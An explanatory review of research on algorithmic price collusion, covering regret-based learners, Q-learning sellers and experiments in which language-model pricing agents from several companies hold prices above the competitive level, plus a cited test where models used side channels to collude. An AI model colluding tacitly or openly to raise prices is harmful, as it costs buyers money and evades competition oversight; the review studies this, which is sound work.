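Multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader also keep regret low. A seller's regret is the profit it would have earned by charging the best single price in every past period, against the rivals' actual prices, minus the profit it did earn. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret per period shrinks to zero whatever the rivals do.

Sellers can have no regret and still charge high prices, even though a seller that ignores a profitable undercut might be expected to regret it. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* gives an example with two sellers, no costs, μ = 1 and buyers who always buy, where the equilibrium price is 2. Both sellers always charge the same price, either a low price L or a much higher price H. They charge L in a fraction H/(L + H) of the periods, so both prices contribute equally to profit.

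For example, let L be 5 and H be 50. Both sellers charge 5 in ten periods out of eleven and 50 in the other one. A seller earns 2.50 when the price is 5 and 25 when it is 50, which averages 4.55. If the seller had instead charged a single price throughout, it could have aimed at one of the two situations:

- A price of about 4 undercuts the rival in every period, but wastes the periods in which the rival charges 50. It earns 3.02 on average.
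- A price of about 46 makes a large profit when the rival charges 50, but sells almost nothing when the rival charges 5. It earns 4.11 on average.

No other single price does better, so neither seller has any regret, although both charge at least two and a half times the equilibrium price. The construction works for any L above the equilibrium price if H is large enough that H²e^(−H/L) ≤ L²e^(−L), so prices can be arbitrarily high.

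The sellers have no regret because regret compares their profit only with what a single fixed price would have earned. A seller would still gain by undercutting at each price separately. Replacing 5 with 4 raises its profit in those periods from 2.50 to 2.92, and replacing 50 with 46 raises it from 25 to about 45. Swap regret, a stricter measure, counts these gains by comparing the seller's profit with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one price with another.

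Any algorithm whose average swap regret goes to zero is domination-avoiding, so two such algorithms end up near the equilibrium price. In the example, a price of 46 would have been more profitable than 50 in every period, so a domination-avoiding seller would have stopped charging 50.

The counterexample shows only that some no-regret algorithms can keep prices high. To do so, they would have to coordinate on the pattern of low and high prices, which the standard algorithms in the simulations did not do.

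### Sellers that count future profit

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Calvano and colleagues used it for the sellers in their test market. Each seller keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, p), for every price p that it might charge and every state s, where the state is the pair of prices from the previous period. With two sellers and 15 prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the seller updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

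new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next state]

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and the discount factor δ is 0.95 in the main experiment. The last term makes the entry an estimate of all future profit, not just one period's.

A seller usually charges the price with the highest entry for the current state. To gather information, it sometimes charges a random price instead, with probability e^(−βt) in period t. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues study most closely, α is 0.15 and β is 0.000004. A seller still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% after a million.

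The sellers know nothing about demand or costs and cannot communicate. Each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions, and a session ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached this point, though most took at least several hundred thousand periods.

The average profit gain was 85%, equivalent to all sellers charging about 1.77, compared with 1.47 in equilibrium and 1.92 at the joint-profit price. Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment for 10,000 combinations of α and β and found average gains between 70% and 90%. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, but the sellers also explored each entry of their larger tables less. When three sellers explored more, their gain rose to about 75%. With two sellers, the gain was more than 77% even when their goods were identical.

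### Forcing one seller to undercut

Prices could be high because neither seller has learned that undercutting pays. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices settled, then forced one seller to undercut for a single period by charging its best reply to the other's price. Both sellers then went back to their learned behaviour.

After one seller was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next period. The first seller cut again in that period if its forced cut had been small. Prices then climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the seller that made it.

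Two sellers that have settled at 1.78, the most common shared price, each earn 0.323 per period by the formulas for this market. If one cuts to its best reply of 1.61, it earns 0.355, a gain of 10%. The rival then cuts to about 1.54 on average, whether the forced cut was large or small. If both charge 1.54 in the second period, each earns 0.250, and the undercutting seller loses more than twice what it gained in the first. Over the whole episode, forced cuts from 1.78 lowered discounted profit by 3–4%.

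The Q-table captures this without any explicit plan to retaliate. Charging 1.78 forever is worth 0.323/(1 − 0.95) = 6.46. Cutting to 1.61 earns 0.355 now plus 0.95 times the value of the next state, so the cut pays only if that state is worth more than 6.43. A single period at 1.54 pushes the state's value below 6.43, so the entry for 1.61 ends up lower than the entry for 1.78, and the seller keeps its price.

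A domination-avoiding seller cannot do this. Against a rival at 1.78, a price of 1.61 would have earned more in almost every past period, so such a seller must nearly always abandon 1.78. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* attributes the difference to Q-learning accepting a lower profit now for a higher profit later. Memory of the last prices does not explain it, because domination-avoiding algorithms can have this memory too.

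Calvano and colleagues removed each of these abilities in turn. When the sellers could not remember past prices, the profit gain was only slightly above the level that the coarse price list would produce by itself. As δ fell, the gain shrank smoothly to 16% at δ = 0.35, which agrees fairly well with the critical discount factor of 0.39 for holding the joint-profit price in this market. The gain rose slightly when δ fell further, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a low δ disturbs the learning by making new results count for more in the table.

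Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tested Q-learning sellers of identical goods who see whether demand is randomly high or low in each period before setting prices. Undercutting is more tempting when demand is high, since there are more sales to win. With a high discount factor, the sellers mostly charged the same price in both situations, and every undercut lost more on average than it gained. With a medium discount factor, they cut their prices close to the competitive level when demand was high and kept them up when it was low. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner predicted this pattern in 1986 for sellers who lower their prices in booms to remove the temptation to undercut. The pattern is hard to explain if the sellers are just overlooking profitable cuts.

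### Retaliation or too little exploration

Other researchers think some algorithms charge high prices because they have explored too little. A Q-learning seller updates only its value estimate for the price it just charged. Suppose it tries 1.61 a few times early on, while its rival is still charging random prices, and records a low value. If exploration then fades, the seller may never try 1.61 again or find out that it pays.

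Arunachaleswaran and colleagues trace this account to a 2020 experimental paper by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin and a 2024 theoretical paper by Abada, Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov. The learners in these papers have too little memory to retaliate. They can reach high prices when their ability to explore is limited, but they do not when they have full computing capacity.

Two sellers can also fail to learn that undercutting pays if they always change their prices together. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a result by Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai (2021) in which two identical algorithms without any randomness do this, so neither ever sees what it would earn by undercutting alone. In the test market, when both sellers cut their price from 1.78 to 1.61 at the same time, each earns 0.276 instead of 0.323. A seller that made the same cut alone would earn 0.355.

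Calvano and colleagues take this possibility seriously, citing an earlier study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak (2008) in which Q-learning sellers chose quantities and sold less than in equilibrium, which raised prices. The effect was even larger for sellers that had no memory and gave no weight to future profit, for which retaliation is impossible or pointless. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those sellers had failed to learn.

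For their own sellers, they calculated how much each could gain by switching to the best response to its rival's final behaviour. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, neither could gain anything. The average loss from not playing the best response was only 0.2% of discounted profit. Profits also tended to rise with more exploration, until there was so much that it interfered with learning. If the sellers charged high prices because they had not explored enough, more exploration should have lowered their prices.

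These results do not show that the threat of retaliation is credible, meaning that a seller would want to carry it out. Calvano and colleagues found that the sellers' behaviour very rarely passed this test in every state, including states that arise only after a price cut, though the average loss in those states was below 2%. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between the pairs of algorithms they trained. Retaliation can keep prices high even if it is not the rival's best option, because a seller that undercuts loses money as long as its rival does respond.

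A more serious doubt is whether sellers in real markets would ever learn such behaviour. If a period lasted a few minutes, the learning in the main experiment would take several years or more. Sellers could train their algorithms in advance, but what an algorithm learns is mostly specific to the partner it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

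Luo and colleagues modelled this situation as a game in which each seller chooses a trained algorithm and how quickly it adapts. With equal costs, some equilibria of this game still led to high prices. Q-learning sellers colluded less when they played for fewer periods or when the entries in their tables started low, as if they expected the rival not to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues had found that unequal costs reduced the profit gain only moderately, from 85% to 71% when one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's. But when Luo and colleagues let the sellers choose their strategies rationally, unequal costs reduced collusion substantially.

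Luo and colleagues also compared Q-learning with UCB, a simpler method that adds a bonus to the average profit of prices it has seldom tried. Some Q-learning sellers kept prices high even against a rival that responded as profitably as possible. UCB sellers often charged high prices with the partner they had trained with, but such a rival could exploit them. Both explanations seem to be right for some algorithms. Undercutting a trained Q-learning seller usually loses money, but a UCB seller's training partner has often missed a chance to profit by undercutting it.

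### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can also stay high when neither seller retaliates or makes a mistake. In their model, two sellers with no costs compete for buyers who always buy, and the highest price they can charge is 1. One seller, the learner, commits to a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimizer, knows this and chooses its own pricing strategy.

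In the simplest case the goods are identical, so the equilibrium price is close to zero. Suppose the optimizer picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every period. A learner that charges x makes the sale whenever the optimizer's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − x, so it earns x(1 − x) on average. This is largest at x = 1/2, so a no-regret learner will settle there and earn 0.25. The optimizer undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average.

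The optimizer can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. Suppose it charges a price above x with probability 0.37/x, for every x between 0.37 and 1, so that its price is almost exactly 1 in 37% of periods. The learner then earns 0.37 at any price in that range. If the optimizer charges the top price slightly more often still, the learner settles just below the top, which is now its best price. The learner sells in the 37% of periods when the optimizer charges the top price. The optimizer sells in the other 63%, at an average price of 0.58, and also earns 0.37. Buyers pay an average of 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed nearly the same figures for lists of up to 200 prices.

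The optimizer gives up sales in the 37% of periods when it charges the top price, although a slightly lower price would win every buyer. In return, the learner's price stays high. If the optimizer always charged low prices, the learner would learn to charge low prices too. This strategy involves no threat, because the optimizer draws its price from the same distribution in every period, whatever the learner does.

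The main theorem applies more generally, to any no-regret learner and any optimizer that earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random. Both sellers then earn at least a fixed fraction of the highest possible profit, however finely the price list divides the range from 0 to 1. The theorem also holds under logit demand.

The proof for logit demand first bounds what the optimizer earns with random prices. A learner that charged 1/2 would face a higher price about half the time, and would then win at least half the buyers, so it would earn at least 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. A price below 1/8 cannot earn that much, so the learner charges at least 1/8. The optimizer charges less than 1/8 about an eighth of the time, at an average price of 1/16, and wins at least half the buyers when it does. It therefore earns at least about 1/256. (The paper's figure of 1/128 leaves out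 the last factor of one half, but the argument works with any positive constant.)

The learner also earns a fixed fraction. If the optimizer earns an average of y per period, it must charge y/2 or more in at least a fraction y/2 of the periods, because otherwise its average profit would be below y. In those periods, a learner charging y/2 would win at least half the buyers, so always charging y/2 would earn at least y/2 × y/2 × 1/2 = y²/8 per period on average. A no-regret learner does at least this well in the long run.

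If the learner also has no swap regret, the optimizer can draw its prices from a fixed distribution such that neither seller can noticeably raise its average profit by switching to any other algorithm. The high prices then result from a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. They fall outside the usual definition of collusion, which requires retaliation, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to be wider.

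The result is compatible with the theorem about domination-avoiding sellers because that theorem requires every seller to be domination-avoiding. The learner may be, but the optimizer keeps charging a top price when a lower one would earn more in every period. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite two proposals to use swap regret as a test for collusion, one by Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang and one by Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner. If both sellers pass this test, prices are competitive. In the example above, the learner passes and still earns 0.37 per period, so an authority that examined only the learner's algorithm would find nothing wrong.

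## Language models as sellers

Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn how to price. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage, can set prices from the first period with only written instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms already using such tools.

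### Two sellers and two prompts

Fish and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 set both sellers' prices in the standard test market in runs of 300 periods, with a separate call to the model for each seller in each period. The prompt contained the unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profit, but not the demand formula. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, it also wrote down its plans and insights for inclusion in the next prompt.

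The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both asked for the highest long-run profit. One, called the profit prompt here, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the sales prompt, encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

With the sales prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the equilibrium price of 1.47 and the joint-profit price of 1.92. The profit prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the joint-profit price, and to profits close to the joint-profit level. The sales prompt gave the model no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked the model 20 times with each prompt whether pricing below the competitor usually sells more, it always answered yes.

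In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 0.272 per buyer, a profit gain of 43%. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 in every period would each earn 0.325, so prices must have varied considerably between runs or sellers.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* used the same design with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the sales prompt, but prices under both were lower than with GPT-4. In the seven runs per prompt that kept the market's original currency units, the average price was 1.73 with the profit prompt and 1.40 with the sales prompt. At a common price of 1.40, a seller gains by raising its price, so the sales prompt had led sellers to cut prices further than was profitable.

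### Price wars in the sellers' notes

To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues examined the plans that GPT-4 wrote. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of those 221 came from runs with the profit prompt.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, they reset finished runs to an early period, deleted the seller's insights, and replaced its plan with a sentence from another run about avoiding price wars. The model then set a new price for that period, which they compared with the original. Over 3,024 such tests, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 4% of the joint-profit margin. When the new plan was about undercutting the competitor, prices fell by 0.038. Both tests deleted the insights, so the deletion alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

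The effect also depended on the original prompt. Sentences about price wars raised prices by 0.058 with the sales prompt but only by 0.020 with the profit prompt. This suggests that the profit prompt already made the model cautious about cutting prices.

Sellers also responded to each other's actual prices. With the profit prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller went together with a cut of about 0.010 by the other in the next period. With the sales prompt, the other's cut was about 0.002. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with rewards and punishments. But a seller that ignored the future and always charged its best reply to the rival's last price would follow the rival more closely, cutting by about 0.04 for every 0.10 near a price of 1.80. The Q-learning sellers also responded more strongly, answering a forced cut from 1.78 by dropping to about 1.54.

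In the DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the next-period response was stronger with the sales prompt (0.017) than with the profit prompt (0.008), the reverse of the GPT-4 result. These sellers changed their prices slowly but kept moving them in the same direction. If the rival's 0.10 cut lasted, the estimates imply that the seller would eventually cut its price by about 0.095 with either prompt, compared with 0.020 for GPT-4 with the profit prompt.

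### Four sellers from four companies

Lee tested whether the results change when competing sellers use different models. The market had four sellers, with an equilibrium price of 1.33 and a joint-profit price of 2.05. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, the cheapest model from each company. Lee turned off reasoning (the text a model writes before it answers) or set it to the lowest available level.

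Each seller received a shortened version of the profit prompt, the last 20 periods of prices and its own notes of up to 80 words. Lee ran every market 20 times, for 200 periods each time, and measured the results over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods. The table shows all eleven combinations.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Settled runs |
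|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

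Claude sellers always opened at 2.50 and usually settled on a common price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 15 periods. In half of their runs, DeepSeek sellers undercut each other by a cent at a time until prices were near equilibrium, and in most of the others they settled between 1.60 and 2.20. GPT sellers never settled. In 14 of their 20 runs the price drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, and in two it fell below cost. Their plans contained only a rule to stay close to the rivals' prices, with no profit calculations.

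Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00, and in four runs they settled there. At that price only 7% of buyers buy anything, and each seller earns 0.034, less than half of its equilibrium profit. A single seller that cut its price to 1.79 would have earned 0.543, about sixteen times as much. In their notes, the sellers called the situation a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. They had overlooked the gain from undercutting, so retaliation is not needed to explain these high prices.

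Mixing models did not consistently lower profits. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Mixed markets with Gemini sellers had higher profit gains than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, probably because Gemini started at the highest price and stopped cutting while its price was still high. Markets that combined Claude with DeepSeek or GPT had lower profit gains than that average. Only the market with all four models differed clearly from its single-model average, and none of the effects for pairs of models is statistically significant after correcting for tests of seven mixtures.

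### A few cents below the leader

In every market with two models, the sellers with the lower average price earned more.

| Higher-priced model | Price | Profit gain | Lower-priced model | Price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.09 | 88% | Claude | 2.07 | 95% |
| Gemini | 1.85 | 59% | DeepSeek | 1.79 | 87% |
| Claude | 1.59 | 27% | DeepSeek | 1.53 | 39% |
| GPT | 2.07 | 17% | Gemini | 2.05 | 52% |
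| GPT | 1.60 | −32% | Claude | 1.50 | 25% |
| GPT | 1.63 | −48% | DeepSeek | 1.47 | 26% |

Lee compares Gemini to a price leader, whose high price lets the other sellers earn more by charging slightly less. The logit rule alone explains why the cheaper sellers earn more at these prices, but not why the price gap lasts. After period 30, when a rival first priced at least a cent below a Gemini seller, the Gemini seller cut its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. The rate was 18% for Claude, 30% for GPT and 31% for DeepSeek. In the first 30 periods, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek each responded with a cut more than half of the time.

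The gaps were also much smaller than the most profitable undercut. Suppose four sellers all charge 1.85, and one cuts its price while the others wait.

| Price after the cut | Cutting seller's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.83 | +4% | −2% |
| 1.79 | +12% | −6% |
| 1.52 (best reply) | +43% | −38% |

A cut of six cents, the average gap between Gemini and DeepSeek, brings in about a quarter of the largest possible gain and costs each rival only 6% of its profit. A cut to 1.52 would cost the rivals far more and so make a response more likely. Lee did not test larger cuts, so it is unclear whether the Gemini sellers would have ignored them too.

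They could have gained by responding to the small ones. With two sellers at 1.85 and two at 1.79, a Gemini seller that matched the lower price would have earned about 12% more in the next period.

Lee ranks the models by profit in mixed markets as DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT, and says the market with all four shows the same order, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there. GPT had the lowest average price in that market and still earned the least, so a low average price does not guarantee a high profit for a seller whose price keeps fluctuating.

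Small undercuts also lasted in other experiments. Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 seller the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt. The seller with the sales prompt charged less and earned more, though both charged more than the equilibrium price.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that paired a larger and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. The larger model settled at a price of 1.75 and the smaller one at 1.80. By the logit formulas, going five cents below a common price of 1.80 raises a seller's profit by 5%, while the best undercut, to 1.61, raises it by 11%.

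*How language model agents reshape price competition* found a similar pattern in a market where the cheapest seller wins every buyer. In one run with two sellers based on Gemini 3 Flash, one charged the maximum price throughout the last 100 periods. The other matched that price two thirds of the time and undercut it by one price step the rest of the time, earning 66% of the total profit. The paper calls this "anchor-and-harvest". Its evidence for mixed markets comes from single runs, none of which used logit demand.

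### Sellers with different goals or information

Keppo and colleagues also tested sellers that differ in how much they value the future, using the prompt to give each seller a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (impatient). They ran each combination of sellers ten times in the standard test market. Each run ended when prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

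Two patient sellers settled at an average price of 1.80, and two impatient sellers at 1.47, the equilibrium price. When a patient seller faced an impatient one, they settled at 1.62. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. The impatient seller would have earned the most at 1.55, but at 1.60 it already earned 99% of that profit.

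Fish and colleagues got a different result with a milder instruction. They added a statement to the sales prompt that earlier profit is better than later profit, but gave no discount factor. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the model's plans mentioned price wars more often than they did without the statement.

Information about the rival's prices matters because a seller can only respond to an undercut that it notices. Suppose a rival notices a one-period undercut with probability ρ and then returns to the equilibrium price permanently. In the notation used earlier, Keppo and colleagues' condition for holding a high price becomes

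δ ≥ (U − K)/[(U − K) + ρ(K − E)]

For two sellers charging the joint-profit price in the test market, this threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices a price cut and 0.56 if it notices half the time.

When Keppo and colleagues kept one of the two sellers from seeing the other's prices, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In the run they describe, the seller that couldn't see prices stayed at 1.60, and the other found that it could keep charging 1.55 without its rival responding.

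*How language model agents reshape price competition* tested a wider range of seller setups in a logit market with two sellers. When the model received the full price history, including the rival's prices, prices were close to the level that maximizes joint profit. Prices differed little between setups where the model returned a single price and setups where it returned probabilities for different prices. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the gap between the average price and the equilibrium price.

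With both changes (a list of probabilities and a new decision only every 50 periods), prices rose just 13% of the way from the equilibrium price to the joint-profit price. Each setup had only five runs, and some of the results varied widely. The rival's behaviour came up in the models' notes in 96–99% of cases with full histories and visible prices, but in only 3–6% with summaries and hidden prices.

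### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers. They compared every average price with 1.47, the equilibrium price for two sellers. The equilibrium price falls as sellers are added, so this comparison understates how far the larger groups' prices stayed above their own equilibrium prices. The last column of the table uses the correct equilibrium price for each market.

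| Sellers | Average price | Equilibrium price | Increase as published | Increase over the correct price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the joint-profit price of 2.00. This may be partly luck, because 2.00 is a round number that sellers could easily agree on without communicating. Four sellers took much longer to settle than three, and five did not settle within 1,000 periods. The price for five sellers is the lowest charged in the final period, so it probably understates the average.

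An additional seller can also lower the prices an existing pair charges. When *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* added its randomly priced third seller, the average price of the two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers fell from 1.73 to 1.33 with the profit prompt and from 1.40 to 1.29 with the sales prompt. Both lower prices are below the pair's equilibrium price in that market, 1.389, so each seller would have gained by raising its price a little. With the profit prompt, a warning that the market was being monitored lowered the price less, from 1.73 to 1.58.

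### Why the results differ

The OpenAI models set very different prices across these experiments. Two GPT-5.2 sellers with a high level of reasoning charged 1.79 on average, between the equilibrium and joint-profit prices. The prices of Lee's GPT-5 nano sellers, which used minimal reasoning, mostly drifted far above the joint-profit price.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers settled at 2.31, where each earned only slightly more than in equilibrium and could have doubled its profit by undercutting to 1.76. Two impatient sellers settled at 1.05, barely above cost, where either could have more than tripled its profit by charging 1.33. The smaller models may be worse at finding profitable prices, but the experiments also differ in their prompts and the number of sellers.

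In the GPT-4 tests, plans about avoiding price wars raised prices. But in Lee's experiment, DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53% of periods and charged much less than Claude sellers, which mentioned them in 4%. Sellers may write about price wars because they are already in one. The tests that replaced the sellers' plans avoid this problem because the researchers chose the text, but they measured only the next period's price.

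Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers weaken collusion, while Lee finds no general effect of mixing models. These findings may be compatible. An impatient seller has less reason to keep its price high, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot respond to a cut. Pairing different models does not necessarily make a seller impatient or hide its rival's prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired the larger and smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the average price was 1.78, almost the same as with two copies of the larger one.

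Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since most setups had between 5 and 21 runs. Lee ran each market ten times on one day and ten times on the next, with identical settings. In the market with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the average profit gain was 5% on the first day and 65% on the second.

The level of reasoning could also matter. In single runs with GPT-5.6 Terra in a winner-takes-all market, *How language model agents reshape price competition* found that two sellers with slightly different setups split the profit equally at the maximum price when reasoning was off. With medium reasoning, the price stayed high but one seller took 96% of the profit. Lee's cheap models with minimal reasoning may therefore have missed profitable undercuts that stronger models would find. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to change as companies release new ones.

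All of these markets are simulated, with a fixed demand rule that the sellers had to learn from their own sales. Real demand changes over time, and buyers may react to price changes in ways that the logit rule leaves out. The sellers could affect one another only through prices, but Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.
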